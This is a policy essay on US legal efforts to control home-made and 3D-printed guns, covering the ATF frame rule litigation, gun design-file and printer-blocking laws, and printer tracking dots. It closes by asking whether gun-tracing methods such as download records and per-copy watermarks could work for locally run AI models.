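Gun manufacturers, home gunsmiths and gun-rights groups sued before ATF could enforce the rule. They argued that the 1968 Act doesn't cover kits or unfinished frames, no matter how close to completion they are. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, agreed and struck down the rule in 2023. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, largely upheld his decision and called the rule an attempt to create new crimes without Congress. The Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule while the case continued.

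On March 26, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by 7 votes to 2. Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on ordinary language. People often call an object by its name before it is finished or assembled, and they would still call a disassembled rifle a weapon. The Act also treats a starter pistol as a weapon because a person can convert it to fire bullets. The Polymer80 kit takes no more time or skill to complete than that conversion, so it is a weapon too. Gorsuch applied similar reasoning to frames, and noted that ATF had treated some unfinished ones as firearms for decades without objection from the plaintiffs.

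The decision was narrower than the vote suggests. Because the plaintiffs had challenged the rule as a whole, the government only had to show that the Act covered some of the products. Gorsuch acknowledged that other kits might be too incomplete for the Act to cover, and left those for later cases. The Court did not consider whether the rule violates the Constitution.

Critics still think that Congress should have made the decision. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* argues that Congress had more than fifty years to add kits to the Act and repeatedly declined. That argument has some force because a seller who gets the definition wrong can go to prison, and courts generally expect elected lawmakers to define crimes. But Congress can fail to amend a law for many reasons, so its inaction is weak evidence of what the Congress of 1968 meant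 by "readily".

### The constitutional challenge

After losing in the Supreme Court, some of the plaintiffs went back to O'Connor with arguments that the justices had not addressed. These plaintiffs included Defense Distributed, which sells some of the products, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The foundation's *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026) described the products as parts that needed more manufacturing before they could function as frames.

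O'Connor ruled for them on August 17, 2026 (Reuters, *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules*, 2026). He found that the rule violates the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms and is too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

The vagueness finding concerns the eight factors. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), O'Connor wrote that the rule does not establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, so people have to guess and ATF has too much discretion. This is probably the strongest complaint against the rule. Two careful people could weigh time, skill and expense and disagree about the same unfinished frame, and one of them might face prosecution. ATF can examine a product in advance and give the maker its opinion, but the business then depends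 on the agency's judgment. A fixed line would be clearer, but companies would soon design products that fall just short of it, which is how the "80 percent" frame arose.

O'Connor based his Second Amendment finding on the Supreme Court's requirement, in place since 2022, that the government show a gun restriction fits the country's historical tradition. The government cited colonial laws that required safety tests for gun barrels and regulated how people stored and moved gunpowder. O'Connor rejected these comparisons because the old laws were meant to prevent explosions and defective products, while ATF's rule is meant to help police trace guns and to keep them from people barred from owning them. He added that making one's own gun was common in early America, and that restricting access to the parts infringes the right to make one.

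NRA-ILA's *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era "Frame or Receiver"* (2026), published by the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, treats the ruling as a model for future challenges. Everytown Law, a gun control group, told Reuters that the ruling was "egregiously wrong" and that nobody has a constitutional right to buy an untraceable kit without a background check. Supporters of the rule can cite the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which called conditions on the commercial sale of arms presumptively lawful. The ATF rule is such a condition because it regulates sellers and still allows people to make guns. Opponents reply that few people can make a gun without buying parts, so burdening the sale of parts also burdens gun making.

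The ruling stops ATF from enforcing the disputed provisions only against Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation's members. It covers four of the company's products: its unfinished frames for M1911 pistols, its G80 build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. The rule remained in force for other sellers. The ruling could still have a broader effect than this short list suggests, because it also protects future members of the foundation, which anyone can apparently join, and because a company that sells by post can supply customers across the country.

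The Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026) reported on August 23 that the Trump administration was considering an appeal. The government normally has 60 days to file one, so the deadline would have been in mid-October. It is unclear whether the administration appealed. It had defended the rule in court even though President Trump ordered a review of gun regulations in 2025. ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated in May 2026, says the agency was still reviewing the definition of a frame or receiver and would publish a proposal if it decided changes were needed.

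### A challenge from the other side

California and the gun control group Giffords had sued because they thought the rule was too weak. They objected that ATF treats a partly completed receiver for an AR-15-type rifle as a firearm only if the seller includes tools or jigs (guides that help the buyer finish it). A customer can buy the receiver from one seller and the jig from another, and neither has to run a background check. In February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco, Edward Chen, found ATF's position arbitrary.

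An appeals court threw the case out on August 21, 2026, four days after O'Connor's ruling. *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords 'ghost guns' challenge* (Stempel, 2026) reported that the three judges, two of them appointed by President Biden, agreed that neither plaintiff had shown that the rule harmed it. Most of the harm the plaintiffs described predated the rule, and the court considered it speculation that wrongdoers would exploit the gap. The judges did not decide whether ATF had drawn the line in the right place.

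As a result, the gap remains open. It also shows why controlling parts is difficult in general, since a seller can divide a regulated product into pieces that each fall outside the definition. ATF could close the gap by treating the receiver as a firearm with or without the jig, but regulating a less finished object would strengthen the vagueness objection.

### Did controlling the parts work?

The most visible sign that it did is that Polymer80 was forced to shut down, as The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported in early 2025. The Trace also reported that recoveries of homemade guns had fallen in cities across the country by the end of 2024, and that the national increase in 2023 was the smallest in the seven years of ATF's data. The decline of about 11% when conversion devices are excluded is further evidence.

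The timing fits, but the rule was only one of several pressures on the company. ATF agents had searched its premises in December 2020, before the rule. Several cities sued it, and in 2023 it agreed to a $5 million settlement with Los Angeles. The cost of these cases might have closed the company even without the rule. But any replacement would now need a license to sell legally.

Murders in the United States also fell by more than a tenth in 2023, after a surge that began in 2020, and the number of guns that police recovered and sent for tracing fell by 1%. Some of the decline in homemade guns probably reflects fewer shootings and fewer gun seizures. But that decline was 11%, much larger than the 1% fall in traced guns, so these factors can't easily explain all of it.

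Other evidence suggests that the 2023 figures understate the rule's effect. Police typically recover guns years after they are sold. If homemade guns follow the same pattern, many of those recovered in 2023 came from kits sold before August 2022, while sellers still had no duty to run checks. The rule could have cut sales sharply without changing recoveries much in its first full year. ATF's published series ends in 2023, just when the effect should start to show.

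State laws might offer a better test, because only some states acted. ATF lists 17 states and the District of Columbia that regulate homemade guns in some way. A rough comparison using its figures has to exclude California, which accounted for 55% of recoveries up to 2021. In the other 16 states and the District of Columbia, annual recoveries in 2022 and 2023 were about 4.6 times the average for 2017 to 2021. In the rest of the country they were about 5.2 times as high, or 4.9 times without North Dakota.

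The difference is small, and the comparison is crude. The laws range from strict bans to minor provisions, and several took effect during or after 2022. States that pass such laws may also train their police to look for homemade guns, which would raise the count even if the law reduced the number in circulation. California's recoveries rose only about 2.5 times over the same period. It has had rules on homemade guns since 2018, but the kits became popular there early, so there was less room for growth. These figures don't establish that state laws reduced the number of homemade guns.

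Compliance with the federal rule was also incomplete. The Trace checked the websites of 12 retailers known for selling kits and found at least four still offering them. A former ATF firearms expert told the outlet that these sellers were probably breaking the rule, though he thought the law was unclear while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Court's 2025 decision left sellers of nearly complete kits much less room to claim that uncertainty.

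Gun-rights writers also question whether the problem was large enough to justify the rule. Weingarten (2025), in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, calculates that homemade guns made up about 3% of the guns police submitted for tracing from 2017 to 2023 and were linked to 1.5% of gun homicides. These figures are fair to cite, but the seven-year average doesn't show that the share was ten times as high in 2023 as in 2017. Police under-reporting also makes the true share uncertain. A rule that stops a rapid increase can be worthwhile while the total is still small, but opponents can reasonably reply that most gun crime would continue without kits.

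Even if every gun kit had a serial number on its frame, police could trace the finished guns only as well as they trace ordinary ones. Suppose police recovered 20,000 such guns and traced them as successfully as other guns. About 16,000 traces would reach a buyer, and in about 2,000 of those the buyer would be the person found with the gun. That match might be more common for kits, since people often buy them to build a gun for themselves. But criminals could pay someone with a clean record to buy the kit, as they now do with finished guns.

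The background check may therefore matter more than the serial number. Among people found with homemade guns in 2022 and 2023 whose age police knew, 39% were under 25 and 6% were under 18. Licensed dealers can't sell a handgun to anyone under 21, but a kit seller who didn't regard the product as a firearm had no duty to ask the buyer's age. The rule closes that route at the point of sale, where there is an identifiable company with money to lose.

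The rule has much less effect on people who don't buy a frame. The Trace found that it had hardly affected people who make guns with 3D printers, because they often use ordinary plastic and parts from hardware stores. After the rule, Defense Distributed focused on selling a desktop machine that makes finished frames from blocks of metal.

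## Controls on gun design files and 3D printers

ATF's 2022 rule depends on a company selling the frame, but someone who prints a frame at home does not buy it from a company. Several states have therefore tried to control the design files and printers that home printing still requires.

### How printing removes the seller

Most home 3D printers build an object from thin layers of melted plastic. A designer draws the part in a computer-aided design (CAD) program and usually exports it as an STL file, which describes the surface as a mesh of small triangles. A program called a slicer divides the shape into layers and writes G-code, a list of instructions such as where to move the nozzle and how much plastic to release. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, then carries out these instructions.

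In 2013, Defense Distributed, the Texas company that later challenged the ATF rule, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. With many newer designs, the owner prints only the frame, the only regulated part, and buys a metal barrel and slide without a background check.

No reliable national figure exists for the share of recovered guns that were printed. ATF's yearly totals combine printed guns with those built from kits, and an officer may not know how someone made a plastic frame. In 2025 the gun control group Everytown for Gun Safety published figures from 20 cities, where police recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and about 325 in 2024. Police across the country reported roughly 21,700 homemade guns to ATF in 2023, not counting conversion devices. Even if the national number of printed guns were five times Everytown's 2024 figure, it would be less than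 a tenth of that total, though the comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and places. An unknown share of the conversion devices was also printed.

The best-known printed gun is the pistol police found on Luigi Mangione when they arrested him in December 2024 over the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Police described the pistol as partly printed. They found Mangione through people in a McDonald's who recognised him from photographs police had published, not through the gun.

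### New Jersey's law on design files

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for some months mailed them to customers on memory sticks and cards. In November the state legislature passed a new law in response.

Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, quotes the two main provisions of New Jersey's law. One makes it a crime to print a gun, receiver, magazine or gun component without a manufacturer's licence or registration. The other makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make any of these things. Giving a file away counts as distributing it. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code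 Is Speech' Case*, notes that a website host in Texas or abroad could face charges if someone in New Jersey downloads a file. Both offences are second-degree crimes, which in New Jersey normally means five to ten years in prison.

Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020. It now screens visitors and refuses anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The law has therefore changed the behaviour of a known company with an address, but it has much less effect on people who already have the files. Defense Distributed's lawyers, Blackman and Flores, write in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the company's earlier releases led to millions of downloads. Anyone with a copy can share it under a false name from another country.

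The law aims to prevent people from making printed guns. It wouldn't help police trace one, even if everyone obeyed it, because a printed frame carries no sign of who downloaded the file.

### The Third Circuit's test for computer code

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation argued that the law violates the First Amendment by censoring speech. After years of dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, the Third Circuit, ruled against them on February 12, 2026.

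The court had never decided whether the First Amendment covers computer code. If it does, judges decide whether the government has justified its restriction on code. If it doesn't, the case ends without that review.

About 25 years earlier, three other appeals courts had considered whether computer code is speech. Two of the cases involved professors who wanted to publish encryption software, which the government treated as a controlled export. The judges found that source code, the form of a program that people can read, conveys ideas. One of these rulings was later withdrawn, but the other, *Junger v. Daley*, still stands in the Sixth Circuit. In the third case, the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban was aimed at what the code could make a computer do.

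In her opinion for the Third Circuit, Krause agreed that code can be speech but didn't assume that it always is. In the court's view, the First Amendment doesn't protect code that only performs a function, with no expressive purpose or use. *Junger* had compared code to a musical score, which few people can read but which still communicates. Krause replied that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that doesn't give anyone a right to do it.

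To decide whether the First Amendment covers a particular piece of code, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether people can read it;
- how people use it in practice;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

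Under this test, a designer who sends colleagues an editable drawing to discuss an improvement would have a stronger claim than a website that sends customers a print-ready file, even if both files describe the same part.

The court did not apply the test to gun files because the complaint contained too little information. The plaintiffs listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but they didn't explain what the files contained, how people used them or which of them the law prohibited. Some were plainly legal, such as text files about federal gun statutes. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add the missing facts, and they had declined. The ruling leaves the New Jersey law in force without deciding whether printable gun files are speech, or whether the state could justify restricting them if they are.

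The plaintiffs also argued that the law was too vague, since a file that is useless to one programmer may be usable by another. The court rejected this argument because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun part is a factual question, and juries regularly answer difficult factual questions. ATF's eight-factor test is harder to defend against a vagueness challenge. The Third Circuit dismissed the Second Amendment claim because no plaintiff had said that the law had stopped them from printing a gun.

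### The petition to the Supreme Court

The full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court in August (No. 26-184).

Blackman and Flores ask the Supreme Court to decide whether the case should have gone back to Texas, and whether code that communicates something needs further proof that it is expressive to be covered by the First Amendment. They argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that code is speech, then considers what the code can do when deciding whether the government may restrict it. They compare code to threats and incitement, which courts treat as speech even though the government may punish them. They also object that the new test requires plaintiffs to provide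 expert-level technical detail before the case has properly begun.

New Jersey can point out that the plaintiffs turned down an opportunity to provide that detail. The lack of a record of what the files contain may also make the case less attractive to the justices. Even if the plaintiffs won on this question, the lower courts would still have to decide whether the state's reasons were good enough to justify the law, and the Second Circuit upheld the DVD ban at that stage.

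New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The Court asked for a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition brief on November 25. As Edwards notes, a single justice can prompt such a request, so it doesn't mean the Court will take the case. Four justices must vote to hear it, and the Court had not announced a decision by early December.

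Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted its five factors in another dispute and denied temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts. The test isn't limited to guns, so a law restricting the publication of AI model weights would probably raise the same questions.

### New York's printer law

Unlike a design file, which can be copied without limit, a 3D printer is a physical product that a company makes and sells. Farrar's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* describes New York's approach as dealing with the problem at its source, the printers. The state enacted the law as part of its 2026 budget. Everytown, in *New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline* (2026), celebrated it as the first state law to require blueprint-blocking technology in 3D printers.

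The law forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in New York without "blocking technology", which must check every file and refuse to print a gun or an illegal gun part, such as an unfinished frame or a conversion device. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) cover machines that cut shapes from solid material as well as those that build them in layers, so they seem to include the desktop machine that Defense Distributed sells for making metal frames.

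The ban doesn't apply yet. State agencies must convene a working group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect, and the group has a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to write rules, and the ban starts a year after that. If each step takes the full time allowed, the ban will start about three years after the law takes effect. If the working group finds that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind.

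The law also lets the state build a library of gun design files, including scans of guns seized by police, for companies that develop detection software. Anyone who gets access must not share the files.

Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales, and people harmed by a violation can sue. A civil penalty of $5,000 per product applies to any "gun industry member", but it is unclear whether that term, which comes from an existing law, covers ordinary electronics shops. A gunsmith with both state and federal licences can buy a printer without blocking technology if the attorney general approves the purchase in writing. The state will therefore have a record of who bought these printers legally.

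### California's AB 2047

CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of California's 3D printer bill, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. An early draft would have had the state certify detection software from January 2028 and ban the sale of printers without it from March 2029. A later draft dropped the certification and moved the ban to December 2029. The legislature then removed the fixed dates. *California AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Passes Legislature, Awaits Governor's Decision* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the amended bill passed the Senate 30 to 10 and the Assembly 60 to 18. Governor Newsom signed it in September.

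| | Later draft of AB 2047 | AB 2047 as signed | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | California's justice department, by September 2028 | The justice department, after ASTM International publishes a standard | The state, after a working group makes recommendations |
| Start of the sale ban | December 1, 2029 | One year after the department's rules | One year after the state's rules |
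| If blocking isn't feasible | No general exception | No rules and no ban | No rules until the working group finds it feasible |
| Disabling the blocker | A crime if done in order to make guns | No new crime | The working group must recommend safeguards against it |

ASTM International is a private organisation whose volunteer committees write technical standards for many industries. From July 2027 at the latest, California's justice department must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology, which must also show that the technology is feasible. Once ASTM has published such a standard, the department has two years to write its own rules, which can go further than ASTM's, and the sale ban starts a year later. If ASTM published the standard by July 2027 and the department took the full two years, the ban would start in mid-2030. If ASTM published it just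 before the July 2029 cut-off, the ban might not start until 2032.

If no standard exists by July 1, 2029, the department no longer has to check. The law would remain, but nothing would trigger its ban. Printer manufacturers can take part in ASTM's work, and those that oppose the law have little reason to help write the standard that would bring it into force.

The signed text of the California law forbids people to sell, offer for sale or transfer for payment a 3D printer without approved blocking technology. Owners can therefore keep and use the machines they already have, but selling one second-hand after the ban starts would apparently break the law unless the department had made an exception. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reported that existing machines are exempt, but the signed text contains no such exemption.

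The law exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry. It also protects people who share gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology, because another California law allows lawsuits against those who distribute such files.

### Objections to blocking, and the replies

One draft of AB 2047 described two ways to block a print job. The printer's firmware could examine the G-code before printing, or the printer could accept G-code from only one slicer, which would check the design first. The signed law does not specify a method.

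The simplest check would compare each file with a collection of known gun files, such as New York's planned library. That would catch an unaltered download, but a user could evade it by changing the shape slightly or printing it in two halves. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* gives the example of a model elephant with a gun part on its side, where the user cuts the part off after printing.

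To catch altered files, the software would have to judge whether a shape could work as a gun part, so it would block some harmless objects. Stevenson (2026) argues in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that reliable detection is impossible because weapon parts often have the same shapes as other parts. A model of a hand drill, for instance, looks somewhat like a gun. Udinmwen (2026) raises the same concern about ordinary machine parts in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*.

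Even accurate software for detecting gun parts would mostly block people who aren't printing them, because so few print jobs involve guns. If one job in 10,000 is for a gun part, and the software catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it would correctly block 95 jobs in a million and wrongly block about 10,000. The real rates are unknown, but manufacturers would have to make false alarms extremely rare to avoid angering customers.

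Privacy is another concern. New York defines the detection algorithm as a "software service", which could run on the printer or on a company's servers. If it ran on servers, the company would receive every design its customers printed, including unreleased products and personal medical devices. AB 2047 and New York's blocking provisions neither require nor restrict storing these files or reporting users. A stored copy of every print job would be the closest equivalent to an AI provider's output log, since police could search it for the design of a recovered gun, but it would also include everything other customers had printed.

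Many printers run open-source firmware such as Marlin or Klipper, so an owner with some technical knowledge can install a version without the check. Hobbyists also build printers from motors, rails and control boards bought separately. If shops started selling those parts together, courts would have to decide whether an unassembled printer counts as a printer, much as they did with gun kits.

In a statement carried by *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026), Bauer-Kahan argued that a printed gun has no serial number or paper trail, and that AB 2047 stops such weapons "at the source". This is a reason to prefer prevention when tracing is likely to fail, but it doesn't show that prevention will work. A better answer to the technical objections is that, under both laws, the bans can't start until experts have found that blocking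 is feasible. However, neither law specifies how many missed guns or false alarms a feasible system may have.

Supporters can also argue that a block doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. A teenager with a shop-bought printer and a downloaded file might give up if the printer won't print it, and young people make up a large share of those found with homemade guns. But one person who removes the block can print guns for many others, just as the two men in Ohio made guns to sell.

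### Tracking dots and banknote detection

Makers of office equipment have marked output and blocked copying for decades. Most colour laser printers and copiers add a pattern of yellow dots to every page. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre across and almost invisible on white paper, but they show up under a magnifying glass and blue light. Xerox researcher Peter Crean told *PC World* in 2004 that the company had developed its version about 20 years earlier to ease fears that people would use its colour copiers to counterfeit money.

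In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the pattern from one line of Xerox printers. It was a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated across the page, that contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Investigators can use the serial number to ask the manufacturer who bought the printer, much as ATF asks a gun maker about a pistol.

No US law requires the dots. EFF concluded from government documents that the major manufacturers had probably all secretly agreed with governments to add them. Customers were not told. In 2008 the European Commission acknowledged that the dots could violate people's rights to privacy and data protection.

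The dots became widely known in 2004, when Dutch investigators used them to track counterfeiters who had used a Canon colour laser printer. In 2017, The Intercept published a scan of a leaked report from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and outside researchers read the dots in it to find a printer serial number and a printing date of May 9. However, the FBI's account of how it found the leaker, a contractor named Reality Winner, doesn't mention the dots. NSA logs showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. The dots could have confirmed which printer she used, but the logs were enough to identify her.

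In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released a free program that reads the dots and can hide a page's pattern by adding more. Most people never hide the dots, and many don't know they exist.

Banknote detection prevents copying. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that some colour copiers detect a fixed arrangement of five small circles, which central banks print on euro notes and many others. A copier that detects the circles will not make a normal copy. A group of central banks also developed software that recognises protected notes and offered it free to manufacturers. Adobe acknowledged in 2004 that it had added the software to its image editor, Photoshop.

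These measures had advantages that blocking 3D-printed guns lacks. Relatively few companies made colour laser printers and copiers, so governments and central banks could negotiate with most of them. The machines were too complicated to build at home, and the controls were hidden in software that owners rarely replaced. The 3D printer industry, by contrast, includes many small manufacturers, and its customers are used to modifying their machines.

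Copying banknotes is also much easier to prevent than printing guns. There are few banknote designs, and the central banks that choose them can add a mark for machines to recognise. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to print a convincing copy. People who design printable guns have an incentive to avoid detection, and will change a shape if a detector recognises it.

Neither New York nor California requires 3D printers to mark what they make, although a mark would be closer to a serial number than a block on printing guns is. An owner could sand or melt a visible mark off a plastic frame, but the tiny flaws that a printer leaves by accident may be harder to remove. In 2018 researchers at the University at Buffalo printed five door keys on each of 14 printers, scanned the keys, and used these flaws to match them to the right printers with 99.8% accuracy. A laboratory could in principle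 do the same with a printed gun, but police would usually have to find the suspect's printer first, or another object it had made, for comparison.

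## Does the comparison between home-made guns and local AI hold?

Regulators have tried to control home-made guns through their parts, design files and printers. Several writers have compared downloadable AI models with weapons, mostly to argue about who should have the models. For tracing, the narrower question is whether police could trace an output to a person through a record attached to something that local AI users need, as they can trace a gun to its buyer through a serial number.

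### How people have used the comparison

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that policymakers study earlier technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, later said that publishing large models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*). Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argued that believing in open-source software such as Linux doesn't commit anyone to making every risky technology public (Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*).

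*Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble* (Wroe, 2026), which also appeared as Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, starts from the American slogan about good guys with guns stopping bad ones. Wroe argues that security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse. Volunteers who fix a model's flaws don't solve that problem, because other people can remove its safeguards.

Gun-rights writers have used the comparison too. Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that dangerous technology should be in many hands. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* argues that gun control has failed and that the same approach would fail with AI. It supports limits on particular uses instead, such as a ban on letting AI run power plants.

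Supporters of open models usually use a different comparison. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August compares open-weight models to the open software on which American engineers built their companies. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries ridicules the nuclear comparison as an excuse for keeping capable models away from ordinary people.

Guns are a better comparison for tracing than nuclear weapons or open-source software, because millions of people own them lawfully, some people make them at home, and police try to trace them after a crime. Few people could ever get a nuclear weapon, and police rarely need to find out who downloaded Linux. Lee (2025) makes the gun comparison in a short forum post, *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?* Lee argues that authorities can track guns and revoke permission to own them, whereas nobody can retract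 a published model, and calls for fingerprints that lead back to a model's developer. Lee is right about retraction, but American police have no national register of gun owners to consult.

### The argument in four premises

The case for copying gun law to make local AI traceable rests on four premises:

1. Police could trace guns because a licensed seller recorded each sale.
2. Making a gun at home removes that seller.
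3. The law restored some tracing by moving the record to a part that most home makers still bought.
4. Local AI has an equivalent part.

If all four hold, a law could attach a record to that part and recover some of the tracing that local generation removes.

The evidence is strongest for the role of the recorded sale, since most gun traces reach a first buyer. But a sale record would be useless for tracing without a number on the gun that points to it. A hosted AI service's output log is equivalent to the sale record, and the text of a fraudulent email works as its own serial number because the provider can search the log for it. A log can be more precise than a gun trace, since it identifies the account that requested those exact words. The main weakness in the comparison is that the law requires gun dealers to keep their records, while AI providers mostly choose how long to keep theirs.

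Making a gun at home does not remove the seller as completely as the second premise suggests. People who built guns from kits still bought the kits from a company, and even people who print the frame commonly buy a barrel for each gun from an established gun company, according to The Smoking Gun, a gun control website.

A local AI user needs much less from suppliers than someone who makes guns at home. After one download, the user can generate a million emails without dealing with a company again.

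On the other hand, the user doesn't make the model. A developer trained it, usually at great expense, and a hub distributed it. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* points out that open weights divide creation, distribution and use among different parties. The developer and the hub are usually organisations with an address, so a regulator can still find them, even though they aren't involved when the user writes the email.

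The gun evidence supports the third premise least. The largest kit maker closed after ATF's 2022 rule and recoveries of home-made guns seem to have fallen, but ATF's published figures don't show whether police traced more of them to a buyer. The gun history is therefore better evidence that controlling a part reduces supply than that it restores tracing.

The record also leaves out anyone who stops buying the part. Everytown warns that traffickers can print dozens of guns without serial numbers. Some legislators have responded by regulating more parts. Washington State requires serial numbers and background checks for component parts, according to Everytown's *3D-Printed Guns*. Stefan Schaufelbühl, who led a study of printed guns used in crimes, told The Trace that some partly printed designs come with detailed guides to buying the remaining parts without attracting police attention.

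However, few criminals seem to have gone to that trouble. Schaufelbühl and colleagues examined more than 180 media and police reports from around the world and found only eight cases in which someone had fired a printed gun. Such reports miss some cases, and Schaufelbühl expects criminals to use home-built guns more often.

### Does local AI have a receiver?

A receiver is essential, rarely replaced, and still in the gun when police find it. Nothing in local AI has all three properties.

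The largest difference is that police often recover the gun after a shooting, but after an AI-assisted fraud they usually have only the email, which is more like a bullet. Examiners can compare the scratches on a bullet with a gun they already suspect, but the bullet doesn't carry the gun's serial number. Anything that plays the receiver's role for local AI must therefore leave something in the output that points to a record.

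The weights are the most obvious counterpart to a gun's receiver, because no model can run without them. But a receiver is one object in one place, while a million people can have the same weights at once. Copying the file is almost free, and a user needs to get it only once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish their own modified versions. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes that thousands of versions of advanced models on the site have had every safeguard deliberately removed. A criminal who grinds the serial number off a gun makes only that gun untraceable, but someone who trains a mark out of a model can publish the result for everyone.

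Graphics cards are the closest physical match. A few companies design them, nobody can make one at home, and shops could record who buys them. But the text of an email doesn't reveal which card produced it, and some laptops run models without a separate card. Most buyers want a card for games, video editing or design, so almost nobody on a register would have misused AI.

Smugglers already evade controls on much rarer chips. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's export-controlled data-centre chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Gomes favours chips that can prove what they are running, but recognises that older hardware would be a problem during any transition.

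The software that runs the model is a weaker candidate. Like the drill and jig used to finish a gun frame, it comes in many interchangeable versions. Users could remove a check from an open-source program as easily as they could remove a compulsory log. They do return for updates, because a new kind of model often needs a new version of the program, but each update also comes with its source code.

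A download account works like the form a gun buyer fills in at a shop. A model hub could verify each user's name and record which files the user downloaded. Like the gun form, the record would name only the first recipient. Guns also change hands, but a person who shares a model keeps a copy and can share it again. The record also can't link an email to a user unless each copy of the model leaves its own mark in the text it generates.

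The nearest equivalent to a gun receiver with a serial number is a verified download account combined with a mark unique to each copy of the model.

### One million downloads

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one million people download a model, all in a country with 50 million adults. Of these, 1,000 are fraudsters who each use the model to write one email that police later investigate. A detector can read the mark in 80% of the emails and never finds one that isn't there. One fraudster in ten gave the hub a false or stolen identity.

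If every copy has the same mark, the detector identifies the model in 800 cases. The police then have a million possible authors for each email, plus anyone who got a copy from them. The result helps only if the police already suspect somebody. Since 2% of adults have the model, finding it on a suspect's laptop is useful evidence, though weaker if the suspect is a programmer, because programmers are more likely to have such models.

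If every copy has a different mark, the detector again reads 800 emails, and the hub's records link each mark to a name. The name is right in 720 cases, and in the other 80 it is false or belongs to a victim of identity theft.

Now suppose one downloader posts her copy on a file-sharing site. Fraudsters have a reason to prefer it, since it carries someone else's mark, and 700 of the 1,000 emails come from people who used it. The detector reads the mark in 560 of those, and all 560 point to her. It reads the mark in 240 of the other 300, which lead to 216 right names and 24 false ones.

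| Mark | Right person | Wrong or false name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every copy | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Different in every copy | 720 | 80 | 200 |
| Different in every copy, with one copy posted online | 216 | 584 | 200 |

The unique mark still identifies 216 people whom a shared mark would not. But most of its identifications are now wrong, and an investigator with a single email can't tell whether a given one is correct. The woman may not have posted the file herself, because a hacker could have stolen it from her computer. Once several unrelated cases had led to her, police would probably realise that her copy was circulating. From then on, her mark would be no more useful than one shared by everybody who took the file.

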